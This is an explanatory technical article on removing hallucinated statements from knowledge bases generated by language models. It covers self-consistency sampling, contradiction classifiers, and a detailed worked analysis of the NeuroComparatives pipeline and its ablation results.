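# Filtering Hallucinated Statements out of Generated Knowledge Bases with Self-Consistency and Contradiction Classifiers

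## Knowledge bases generated by language models and the errors in them

A knowledge base is a collection of facts in a form that software can search and combine. The facts may be plain sentences ("Munich lies in Bavaria") or triples, which split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Munich, locatedIn, Bavaria). Triples suit exact queries, since a program can find everything in Bavaria by selecting the triples with the relation "locatedIn" and the object "Bavaria". Sentences can express conditions and comparisons that a fixed list of relations leaves out, but they are harder to search because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

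People have long written knowledge bases by hand or extracted them from documents. In a generated knowledge base, a language model, which is a program trained to predict text, writes the statements from what it learned in training. This is quick and cheap, but some of the statements are false. One remedy is a contradiction filter, which uses a classifier to compare many statements about the same subject in pairs and discards those that conflict with others.

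### From extracting facts to generating them

Extracting triples from documents takes several programs run in sequence. They find the names in a sentence, work out which names and pronouns refer to the same thing, match them to known entities, and identify the relation between them. A mistake in an early step can cause errors in the later ones. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether one could query a language model directly instead. They turned triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences, so that (Dante, born-in, Florence) became "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as stored in the model if the model predicted the missing word.

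The best model tested was BERT-large, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in text. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but the researchers had given it sentences known to express the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT-large's accuracy varied widely by type of relation. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities, but 24.3% on relations where many subjects pair with many objects. On birth dates, in a separate test set, it scored 1.4%.

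The test allowed only single-word answers and one hand-written phrasing per relation, so Petroni and colleagues regarded the scores as a lower bound. Later work also gave reasons to discount the scores. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when experimenters added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and that BERT could guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording.

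*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) went beyond testing a model's knowledge and used it to build a knowledge base. The researchers had GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, write commonsense triples about everyday events, such as (X starts running, effect, X gets in shape). Prompted with examples from ATOMIC, a collection written by people, GPT-3 produced 165,000 events. For each event, the researchers then generated ten inferences for each of seven relations. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.46 million triples, at an estimated cost of $6,000. ATOMIC holds about 600,000 triples for the same relations, at an estimated cost of $40,000.

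Human raters accepted 86.8% of the human-written triples they saw and 78.5% of GPT-3's. To close the gap, West and colleagues trained a critic, a classifier that reads one triple and estimates whether a person would accept it, using human verdicts on 10,000 of the generated triples. The faults it learned to catch included awkward phrasing and logical errors, such as a triple in which X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. Discarding the lowest-scoring fifth of the generated collection raised acceptance to 88.4%. Keeping only 2.5 million triples raised it to 96.4%, well above the rate for human-written triples. The raters' figures imply that this strictest cut also discarded more than half of the acceptable triples, reducing them from about 5.1 million to about 2.4 million.

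Such losses are tolerable because of overgeneration, the practice of producing far more candidate statements than will be kept. Newer models still require selection. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for *GPTKB v1.5*, and about three quarters of those they checked were true. But a critic like West's needs thousands of human labels and evaluates each statement separately. A contradiction filter, like the one used to build NeuroComparatives (a generated collection of comparisons), checks each statement against the other candidates.

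### Why one prompt yields many statements

Comparing candidates is informative only if they can differ, and they can because of how language models generate text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks one token, often by a random draw, which is called sampling. The decoder adds that token to the text and the process repeats, so a single different draw can change the rest of the sentence.

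A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If *z*(*v*) is the score of token *v* and *T* the temperature, then

P(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*u*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. At *T* = 1, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, the model's learned probabilities stand unchanged, and as *T* approaches 0 the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

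Two examples from Petroni and colleagues illustrate this. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT assigned about 17% each to Rome and Florence (the correct answer), about 15% to Naples, and less to Milan and Bologna. For the native language of the actor Mammootty, it assigned about 82% to Malayalam, which is correct. BERT fills gaps rather than writing running text, but the arithmetic of sampling is the same. Ten draws at *T* = 1 would produce Malayalam roughly eight times, while the birthplaces would vary among several Italian cities.

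Halving the temperature raises the probability of Malayalam to about 98% and leaves Rome and Florence equally likely. At *T* = 0, the model would give whichever city had the slightest lead every time, so agreement among ten answers would not be evidence that the city was correct. Any method that treats agreement as evidence therefore has to sample at a temperature above zero.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that outputs can vary a little even at temperature 0, mainly because servers process requests in batches whose size changes with load, which changes the rounding in the arithmetic. This variation is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling.

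### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as model output that is fluent but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and their annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. GPT-3 is several generations old, so this figure can't be used to estimate the accuracy of current models.

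The word "hallucination" covers errors with different causes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are the same. A model trained on text that repeats a popular misconception, however, can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, does not help with these consistent errors.

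The most important distinction for a contradiction filter is between errors that vary and errors that repeat, because only errors that vary produce conflicting statements.

### Two premises

The filter relies partly on the fact that two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so a contradiction proves at least one error. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a detection method based on this premise. In one of its examples, ChatGPT described the PlayStation 4 as the eighth generation of consoles in the PlayStation series, and also as the fourth. Fourth is correct, but a reader can tell that there is an error without looking anything up. Not needing outside sources is an advantage over fact-checking, because Mündler and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions using online text.

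When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction does not show which one, and both may be false. In 63.1% of the ChatGPT contradictions that Mündler and colleagues examined, both sentences were false. Statements can also differ without contradicting each other. Two birthplaces for one composer conflict, but "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with India" and "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with Uganda" can both be true, although in each pair only the named place differs.

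The other premise is that a model's answers are consistent across samples when it has learned a fact and vary when it has not. Manakul and colleagues reason that Lionel Messi appears so often in training text that the model should give "footballer" a high probability after the words "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, so a randomly sampled one will probably be false. There is evidence that probability is linked to correctness. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT was often correct when it assigned its answer a high probability, and Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-3's token probabilities identified false sentences better than chance.

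Agreement among answers is evidence of truth only to the extent that errors vary. Researchers have observed that they tend to, but there are exceptions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning across its samples. Asking a second model may not expose an error either. Hu and colleagues note that a GPT model and a Llama model both gave a wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

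### From counting votes to comparing statements

The name "self-consistency" comes from a method for reasoning problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to write out its working before giving an answer. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most frequent final answer, regardless of the working. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, whose questions about everyday knowledge are closer to the contents of a knowledge base, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

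Voting can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reaches the right answer only 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its answers are spread over many values, the right one still gets the most votes. Voting fails when errors cluster. If 40% of samples give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, drawing more samples only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

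Agreement among open-ended statements is hard to count. Solutions to an arithmetic problem all end in a number, so it is easy to count how many match. But forty sentences about aluminium may concern its weight, price, uses and melting point. Most of them neither support nor contradict one another, and two that agree may have almost no words in common. Wang and colleagues limited their method to problems with a fixed set of answers, and noted that extending it to open text would require a good measure of consistency, such as whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

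A contradiction classifier is a model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It lets the filter compare sentences that share no answer slot, but the result is weaker than a vote because the filter only removes statements that other candidates contradict, rather than selecting the answer with the most support. It therefore keeps a false statement if no other candidate addresses the same point.

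### Precision and recall

A filter's precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged. Its recall is the share of all items that should have been flagged that it did flag. Both measures depend on whether the items are pairs of statements, which a contradiction classifier flags, or individual statements, which users of a knowledge base care about.

In a hypothetical knowledge base of 1,000 statements, 300 statements are false and 125 pairs are contradictory. The classifier flags 100 pairs, all of them real contradictions, and no statement appears in more than one flagged pair. Its precision on pairs is 100% and its recall is 80%.

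Suppose the filter discards both statements in each flagged pair. If both are false in 63 of the pairs, roughly the rate that Mündler and colleagues found for ChatGPT, and only one is false in the other 37, the filter discards 163 false statements and 37 true ones. Its precision on statements is 163 out of 200, or 81.5%, and its recall is 163 out of 300, or about 54%. The knowledge base still contains 137 false statements, and their share falls from 30% to about 17%. The filter makes these errors even though the classifier was right about every pair it flagged.

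## How NeuroComparatives generated and filtered its statements

*NeuroComparatives* (Howard, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a knowledge base of 8.8 million comparisons between everyday objects, such as "Compared to helicopters, planes can often carry more cargo". About 99% of the statements came from GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, so the accuracy figures do not describe current models. The pipeline is still useful to study because the researchers reported how many candidates remained after each stage, and because people rated statements produced with and without the contradiction filter.

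Because the model was small and open, the researchers could change how it selected words, which the interfaces of proprietary models did not allow, and could afford to generate hundreds of millions of sentences. Overgeneration suits a weak model because the collection can still be good even if only a few of the 300 statements about two objects are, as long as the later stages find those few.

### Choosing the entity pairs

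Howard and colleagues paired only objects of the same class, because a model will complete a comparison between any two things, even cucumbers and cars, but few people would find the result useful. They started from two broad Wikidata classes, "physical object" and "artificial physical object", and collected the classes up to two levels below them. This gave about 1,500 classes containing 23,000 entities. Many of the classes were incomplete, so the researchers added up to 100 related terms to each with CategoryBuilder, a program that extends a list of similar things, which raised the total to 40,000 entities.

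Some of these entities were obscure, such as "home keg tapper". The researchers dropped every entity that occurred fewer than 100 times in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and then every class with fewer than two entities left. This left 15,476 entities in 568 classes. A model is more likely to have learned facts about things that appear often in its training text, so dropping rare entities probably prevented many false statements.

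Any two entities in a class formed a pair. A class of 10 entities yields 45 pairs and a class of 100 yields 4,950, so the large classes supplied most of the comparisons. NeuroComparatives turned each pair into a prompt with the template "Compared to [first entity], [second entity]". To remove clumsy or nonsensical prompts, it discarded the 30% that GPT-2 XL scored as least probable. That left 1,741,962 prompts, one for each remaining pair.

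Some strange pairs remain in the *NeuroComparatives* dataset released on Hugging Face. One entry puts air purifiers and graffiti in the class "suiting". Another pairs jumbles with ciabattas as foods, and GPT-2 XL wrote that ciabattas are "generally easier to read". Comparing statements with one another cannot fix a pair that makes no sense.

### Decoding under word constraints

Given only the prompt, GPT-2 XL might have continued with a story or conversation, so Howard and colleagues used NeuroLogic, a decoding algorithm that favours sentences containing certain words and avoids others, to get comparisons. Each run required an auxiliary verb, such as "have" or "are", and an adverb of frequency, such as "typically" or "often". It excluded pronouns, some punctuation marks and connectives such as "because" and "although". The sentence also needed a comparative adjective, but the researchers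 did not choose one in advance. Instead, the algorithm favoured the five to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability at each step. The researchers also modified NeuroLogic to control the order of the required words, since a sentence can contain all of them without being a comparison.

NeuroLogic is a form of beam search. Instead of committing to one token at a time, it keeps several partial sentences (15 in this case), extends them all, and retains the most promising. It scores a partial sentence *y* that follows the prompt *x* as

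score(*y*) = log P(*y* | *x*) + λ × (share of a required phrase already written),

where λ is a large positive number. Suppose the required phrase is "more expensive" and the sentence so far is "Compared to train tickets, airline tickets are generally more". Half of the phrase is there, so the sentence earns half of the bonus. Without the partial credit, the search might drop this sentence before it reached "expensive".

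Unlike the sampling methods described earlier, beam search makes no random draws, so temperature plays no part. Howard and colleagues varied the candidates by changing the required words. They ran 30 passes over every entity pair, each with a different combination of verb and adverb, and kept ten sentences from each pass. The five verbs and five adverbs they list would make only 25 combinations, but the lists are probably incomplete, since many released statements use "can", which is not among the verbs. The 30 passes produced 300 candidates per pair and 522 million in all, and took 64 graphics processors about five weeks.

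Changing the required words can still test what a model has learned. If GPT-2 XL has learned that planes are faster than helicopters, it should generate that claim after "are typically" as well as after "are often". But a claim's frequency among the 300 candidates doesn't estimate the probability the model assigns to it, because the candidates aren't random samples. The ten sentences from one pass are the ten best results of a single search, and several may be the same claim in slightly different words.

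The prompt also let the model lengthen the second entity's name. In the released data, "Compared to bird's nests, stew" became a statement about stewpots, and "Compared to admirals, command" became "Compared to admirals, commando pilots are often smaller". Such sentences may satisfy every word constraint without comparing the intended pair.

### From 300 candidates to five

The table shows the statement counts for an average entity pair at each stage of the pipeline. Howard and colleagues reported the shares as approximate percentages, so the counts in the middle rows are approximate too. The last column gives the number of ways to pick two of the remaining statements.

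| Stage | Share of candidates left | Statements left per entity pair | Possible pairs of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 100% | 300 | 44,850 |
| Deduplication | 17% | 51 | 1,275 |
| Grouping by constraint | 9% | 27 | 351 |
| Contradiction filter | 5% | 15 | 105 |
| Selection of the best-scoring | 1.7% | 5 | 10 |

Deduplication removed far more than any other stage. The researchers converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then grouped sentences whose embeddings were close. From each cluster, the researchers kept the sentence with the best NeuroLogic score, which for a finished sentence of *N* tokens is

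S = (1/*N*^0.1) × Σ log P(*token* | *the text before it*).

The sum includes every token in the sentence. Log probabilities are negative, so each added token lowers the sum, and dividing by *N*^0.1 offsets little of this. If every token had a log probability of −1, a sentence of 8 tokens would score about −6.5 and one of 16 tokens about −12.1. The score therefore favours short sentences made of probable words. It has no separate term for truth, although Petroni and colleagues found with BERT that a model's probabilities carry some information about whether it is right.

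Clustering by meaning could remove contradictions before the classifier checks for them. Two sentences that differ only in "heavier" and "lighter" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be similar enough to put them in the same cluster. Only the more probable sentence would then be kept, whether or not it is true. This did not always happen, since some opposites reached the final dataset, but Howard and colleagues do not report how often it did.

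The next stage grouped the remaining sentences by their verb, adverb and adjective and kept the best-scoring sentence in each group. For example, it kept only one of the sentences that used "are", "often" and "cheaper". This was meant to make the statements more varied, but it only partly succeeded. The final five statements for one entity pair include both "shotguns have a more rugged appearance" and "shotguns are often considered more rugged".

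#### Why deduplication comes first

The contradiction filter compares every pair of statements, so *n* statements require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, a number that grows roughly with the square of *n*. Reducing the candidates from 300 to 27, a factor of about 11, reduces the comparisons from 44,850 to 351, a factor of about 128.

Over 1.74 million entity pairs, the two earlier stages reduce the classifier's comparisons from about 78 billion to about 610 million. The second figure is somewhat too low, because entity pairs with more candidates than average add more comparisons than those with fewer save. Even so, the classifier would have needed over a hundred times as much computation without the earlier stages.

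Duplicates would also distort the filter's decisions, which depend on how many other candidates a statement contradicts. If GPT-2 XL wrote 40 versions of "planes are slower than helicopters" and one sentence saying that planes are faster, the true sentence would contradict 40 candidates and each false one would contradict only one, even though the 40 might all come from the same few searches. With duplicates removed, each of the two claims would contradict one candidate.

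When the 40 sentences are the true ones, the same step removes most of the difference in frequency that a vote would rely on. This loss matters less than it would with random samples, because the frequencies in a beam search are a poor guide to the model's probabilities.

#### What the filter removed and what it missed

The contradiction filter used a pretrained classifier to compare the remaining candidates for each entity pair, and discarded those that contradicted more than half of the others. It reduced the average pool from 27 statements to 15, a cut of about 44% (35% to 53%, allowing for rounding in the reported shares). The researchers then kept the five with the best NeuroLogic scores.

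GPT-2 XL's part of the collection contains 8,709,810 statements, exactly five for each entity pair. The contradiction filter therefore did not change the size of the knowledge base, but it did change which statements were available when the final five were selected by score.

Some contradictions passed through every stage. Of the 40 entity pairs that Hugging Face displays on two pages of the dataset, four have plainly opposed statements among their final five statements. In these statements, sandals are both "often more comfortable to wear" and "typically considered less comfortable" than nightshirts. Money boxes are both easier and more difficult to clean than cavities, and stewed eggs are both smaller and larger than bird's nests. Sensors are both "generally less sensitive to light" and "always more sensitive to light" than apertures. Forty pairs are too few to estimate the rate of contradictions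 in the whole collection.

The required adverbs may be part of the problem. Strictly speaking, one thing can often be smaller than another and also often be larger, so there is some reason not to classify such statements as contradictory. Only the sensor example, which uses "always", is hard to reconcile on any reading. Requiring "often" and "typically" made the model's sentences more accurate as generalisations, but probably also made their conflicts harder to detect.

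At least one plainly false statement also passed the filters and was released, namely that playing cards "often have larger storage capacities" than micro SD cards. None of the other four statements kept for that pair concerns data storage.

### How people rated the statements

Howard and colleagues drew 500 statements at random from their collection and had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge them. Three workers rated each statement and the majority decided. They chose from six labels:

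- True, as in "Compared to homes, office buildings are more expensive to build."
- False, as in the claim that master's degrees are harder to obtain than doctorates.
- Invalid, for sentences that are incoherent or do not compare anything.
- Too vague to judge, as in the claim that video chats "generally have higher levels" than text messages.
- Too subjective to judge, as in the claim that pancakes are better than French toast.
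- Too unfamiliar to judge, for workers who do not know the things compared.

Workers accepted 76.9% of the GPT-2 XL statements. They accepted 58.1% of the statements from WebChild, which an earlier project had extracted automatically from web text, and about 90% of comparisons written by people. The human-written collections each contain fewer than 35,000 comparisons and compare objects only by size.

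These rates measure what ordinary readers find acceptable, which can differ from what is true. The instructions encouraged workers to judge by likelihood when they were unsure, so a plausible falsehood about an unfamiliar object could pass. They also asked workers to accept opinions that most people hold, such as that fresh food is healthier than frozen food.

Howard and colleagues made two checks against existing data, and both gave lower figures. The first used Elephant, a set of 486 size comparisons between animals and vehicles. They found 205 of these in their collection, and GPT-2 XL had the direction right in 67% of them, modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing "larger" or "smaller". They suggest that the narrow subject and their crude method of matching words may account for the gap between 67% and 76.9%. The second check, against Verb Physics, a dataset of physical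 relations such as length and speed, gave 66.7% agreement. This test was fairly lenient, since the researchers used a second classifier to compare each statement with the reference in both directions and counted a match in either.

### What the ablation showed

To measure how much the contradiction filter contributed, Howard and colleagues removed it from the pipeline (an ablation) and took another sample of statements. Workers accepted 69.1% of them, compared with 76.9% with the filter. The filter therefore reduced the share of rejected statements by about a quarter, from 30.9% to 23.1%.

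Chance could account for part of the gain, because both rates come from samples. If both samples had 500 statements, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.769 × 0.231/500 + 0.691 × 0.309/500) ≈ 0.028.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a rough 95% interval of 5.5 points either way, so the true gain would probably lie between about 2 and 13 points. NeuroComparatives does not state the size of the ablation sample. If the sample had only 200 statements, the margin would be 7.4 points and the interval would barely exclude zero. The filter most likely helped, but the experiment does not establish by how much.

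The two acceptance rates also give an estimate of what the filter discarded, assuming they apply to the whole pools before and after filtering. For an average entity pair, workers would have accepted about 18.7 of the 27 statements that entered the filter and about 11.5 of the 15 that passed it. The filter would therefore have discarded roughly five bad statements and seven good ones. Its precision in identifying bad statements would be about 41%, not far above the 31% expected from random discarding, and its recall about 58%. The assumption is shaky because the 76.9% rate describes the five statements kept at the end rather than all 15. But the calculation shows how a filter can improve a collection even when most of what it discards is good. Losing good statements mattered little in this pipeline because only five were needed for each pair.

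In the ablation, Howard and colleagues tested the filter at only one pair of thresholds, so it is unclear whether a stricter or looser setting would have done better. They also did not compare the filter with simpler ways of discarding 12 statements, such as dropping those with the lowest NeuroLogic scores.

Statements were rejected for being vague, subjective or incoherent as well as for being false, and the reported rates do not separate these faults. Contradiction filtering could reduce subjective statements as well as false ones. A model trained on text in which people disagree about whether sandals are comfortable may generate both opinions, and the filter would then discard one or both because they conflict. That improves the acceptance rate without removing a hallucination. The 7.8-point gain is therefore evidence that the filter made the collection more acceptable to readers, but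 only indirect evidence that it removed false statements.

### The pipeline with stronger models

Howard and colleagues also ran the pipeline on newer models, at a smaller scale because of the cost. These included OpenAI's InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), ChatGPT and GPT-4, in versions from 2023 or earlier. The researchers could not impose word constraints on these three models, so they gave each one six example comparisons and requested 128 completions for each of about 2,300 entity pairs.

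With GPT-4, workers accepted 89.0% of the statements that came out of the pipeline and 89.4% of the unfiltered output, which was GPT-4's first completion for each prompt. If both samples had 500 statements, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the 0.4-point difference is no evidence that filtering helped or harmed.

Contradiction filtering may still help a model as strong as GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the two sets of statements differ by the whole pipeline, including the final selection of the best-scoring statements. For the OpenAI models, the researchers computed that score with GPT-2 XL because they didn't have the probabilities they needed from the models themselves. Selecting GPT-4's statements with a much weaker model's scores could have cancelled a gain from the contradiction filter.

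Variety could have had the same effect. A model's first completion is likely to be an obvious comparison, such as "planes are faster than helicopters". The pipeline is designed to produce several different comparisons, and the less obvious ones are easier to get wrong. Howard and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises as statements about the same pair share more word sequences. GPT-3's first five completions scored 0.89 and the filtered GPT-2 XL statements scored 0.58, so the pipeline's output was much less repetitive. Isolating the filter's effect on GPT-4 would require removing only that stage and rating the results, as in the GPT-2 XL ablation.

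The number of statements kept also varied between models, for unclear reasons. The pipeline kept 16,300 from InstructGPT, 10,700 from ChatGPT and 6,600 from GPT-4, or about seven, five and three per entity pair if each model covered all 2,300 pairs. The limit of five per pair evidently did not apply to every model in the same way. The stronger models might have produced more repetitive statements and lost more of them to deduplication, which would have left the contradiction filter with fewer to compare.

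GPT-4 also left less room for improvement because workers rejected only 10.6% of its unfiltered statements, and some of those were presumably vague or subjective rather than false. Workers accepted 72.7% of InstructGPT's unfiltered statements, which falls between the rates for GPT-2 XL without the contradiction filter (69.1%) and with it (76.9%). With samples of 500, though, either gap could be due to chance.

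## How a contradiction classifier judges two statements

A contradiction filter uses a classifier to judge whether two statements can both be true, and repeats this for many pairs. The classifier is usually a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes one text as the premise and another as the hypothesis. It labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or, if neither applies, neutral.

### What counts as a contradiction

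In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other if they could not both be true in any possible world. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) uses a looser standard, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" meet this standard, although each could have sold the other a boat. It is closer to how people read, but it makes a contradiction strong evidence of an error rather than proof of one.

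The table shows their seven types of contradiction, with shortened examples. The shares come from 131 contradictory pairs they collected from news, Wikipedia and similar texts.

| Source of the conflict | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / a deterrent to crime | 9.2% |
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence / only judges can | 17.6% |
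| Number or date | The explosion killed more than 50 / 28 are confirmed dead | 29.0% |
| Factive or modal word | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy / they entered it | 6.9% |
| Structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 3.1% |
| Choice of words | A commission said a minister did nothing wrong / it accuses her | 21.4% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft's Israeli branch, one of its first abroad, dates from 1989 / Microsoft dates from 1989 | 13.0% |

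A program can often find the first three types by looking up opposites and comparing numbers. The others require a better grasp of what the sentences mean. A 2008 system by de Marneffe and colleagues found three of the five negation contradictions in one test set, but only one of the 12 that depended on world knowledge and none of the 12 that depended on word choice. Neural networks have since replaced such systems.

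The mix of contradiction types depends on the knowledge base. NeuroComparatives always named the two objects in the same order, so few of its conflicts would have come from structure and many from opposite adjectives. An encyclopaedic collection would contain more conflicting numbers. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) classifies 331 Wikipedia facts that conflict with other Wikipedia passages. In 54.7% of them the conflict was numerical, and in 23.0% of them the numbers differed by exactly one, often in a date.

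### From two sentences to three probabilities

A typical NLI model joins the premise and hypothesis into one text, with a marker between them, and passes it through an encoder. This is a neural network that represents each word in the light of all the others, so the model can relate "faster" in one sentence to "slower" in the other. A final layer turns the result into three raw scores: *z*(*e*) for entailment, *z*(*n*) for neutral and *z*(*c*) for contradiction. The softmax formula then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

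P(contradiction) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / [exp(*z*(*e*)) + exp(*z*(*n*)) + exp(*z*(*c*))].

This is the formula that language models use to choose a token, with *T* = 1 and three options instead of a whole vocabulary.

Suppose the premise is "Compared to helicopters, planes are typically faster" and the hypothesis is "Compared to helicopters, planes are typically slower". For illustration, we use invented raw scores of −2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 3.5 for contradiction. Their exponentials are about 0.14, 1.65 and 33.12, which sum to about 34.90. Dividing each by the total gives 0.4% for entailment, 4.7% for neutral and 94.9% for contradiction.

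*TrustDataFilter* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares each new item with the most similar item in a store of trusted knowledge. It takes the classifier's most probable label as the verdict and that label's probability as the confidence. A filter can instead compare only the contradiction probability with a threshold. Either way, a score of 94.9% means that 94.9% of verdicts with that score are right only if the classifier is well calibrated.

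### Swapping premise and hypothesis

Entailment can hold in only one direction, as when "planes are faster and larger" entails "planes are faster" but not the reverse. Contradiction is symmetric, so if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) used this symmetry as a test in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* If a model has learned what contradiction means, its accuracy on contradictory pairs should be about the same when the two statements are swapped.

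The standard design doesn't guarantee that the two results match. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reports that an early NLI model was significantly less accurate when the researchers swapped the two sentences in each contradiction in its test set. A version designed to treat the sentences symmetrically did better. Large language models are also inconsistent. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about a tenth of their contradiction verdicts on mathematical sentences held in only one direction.

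The usual remedy is to score both orders and combine the results. If one order gives a contradiction probability of 0.95 and the other gives 0.30, the options are:

- the mean, 0.63
- the geometric mean (the square root of the product), 0.53
- the lower score, 0.30
- the higher score, 0.95

With a threshold of 0.6, the mean and the higher score would flag the pair, and the other two would not. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023) uses the mean to reduce the effect of word order in the input. *RADAR* (2026), a defence against corrupted search results, uses the geometric mean because it is high only when both scores are high. For scores of 0.99 and 0.05, the mean is 0.52 and the geometric mean is 0.22.

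Using the geometric mean or the lower score makes sense when a filter discards statements based on a few flagged pairs, because a verdict that depends on sentence order is a poor reason to delete a statement. But scoring both orders doubles the number of classifier runs, which for NeuroComparatives would have meant about 1.2 billion instead of 610 million.

### What happens without the neutral class

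SelfCheckGPT, which scores a sentence by comparing it with other passages from the same model, uses a different formula. Manakul and colleagues leave out the neutral score:

P(contradict) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / [exp(*z*(*e*)) + exp(*z*(*c*))].

This two-way score depends only on the difference between the contradiction and entailment scores, so the neutral score does not change the result. The table shows the effect on two hypotheses, again with invented raw scores. The premise for both is that planes are typically faster than helicopters.

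| | "Planes are typically slower" | "Planes can often carry more cargo" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | −2.0, 0.5, 3.5 | −2.0, 4.0, 0.0 |
| Neutral probability | 4.7% | 98.0% |
| Contradiction, three-way | 94.9% | 1.8% |
| Contradiction, two-way | 99.6% | 88.1% |

Speed and cargo are unrelated, and the classifier assigns a 98% probability to the second pair being neutral. The two-way score is still 88.1%, because it leaves out the neutral label and contradiction is more likely than entailment. Raising the threshold would not reliably fix this. If the entailment score fell from −2.0 to −4.0, the two-way score would rise to 98.2%, while the three-way score would still be 1.8%.

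The two-way score is less of a problem in SelfCheckGPT, where the premise is a whole passage about the same subject. If the passage doesn't support a sentence, there is some reason to doubt the sentence, even if the passage doesn't contradict it. But most pairs of single statements are unrelated, so in a pool like that of NeuroComparatives, a two-way score could flag many pairs only because the statements concern different properties.

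*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines three NLI measures of consistency that differ in the same way. For the cargo pair, the entailment probability is 0.2%, the non-contradiction probability is 98.2%, and contrasted entailment, which leaves out the neutral class, is 11.9%. The same raw scores can therefore make two statements look almost perfectly consistent or badly inconsistent, depending on the measure. Bouchard and colleagues found that checking whether whole sampled responses entail a claim worked as well as or better than more complex methods. This entailment check suits long answers to the same question, which tend to have similar content. After deduplication, few candidates in a knowledge base entail one another, so the three-way contradiction probability suits the filter better.

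### What the training data teach

NLI models learn what counts as a contradiction from sentence pairs that people have labelled. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents SNLI, a set of 570,152 such pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photograph (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. At least three of the five labels, including the original, matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

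Whether two statements contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they refer to the same boat. If annotators never assumed a shared event, only sweeping claims could contradict each other, but if they always assumed one, a statement that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court would contradict a statement that someone had a sandwich for lunch. SNLI used photo captions, which helped to solve this problem because two captions of one photo can reasonably share a scene, and its annotators mostly assumed that they did.

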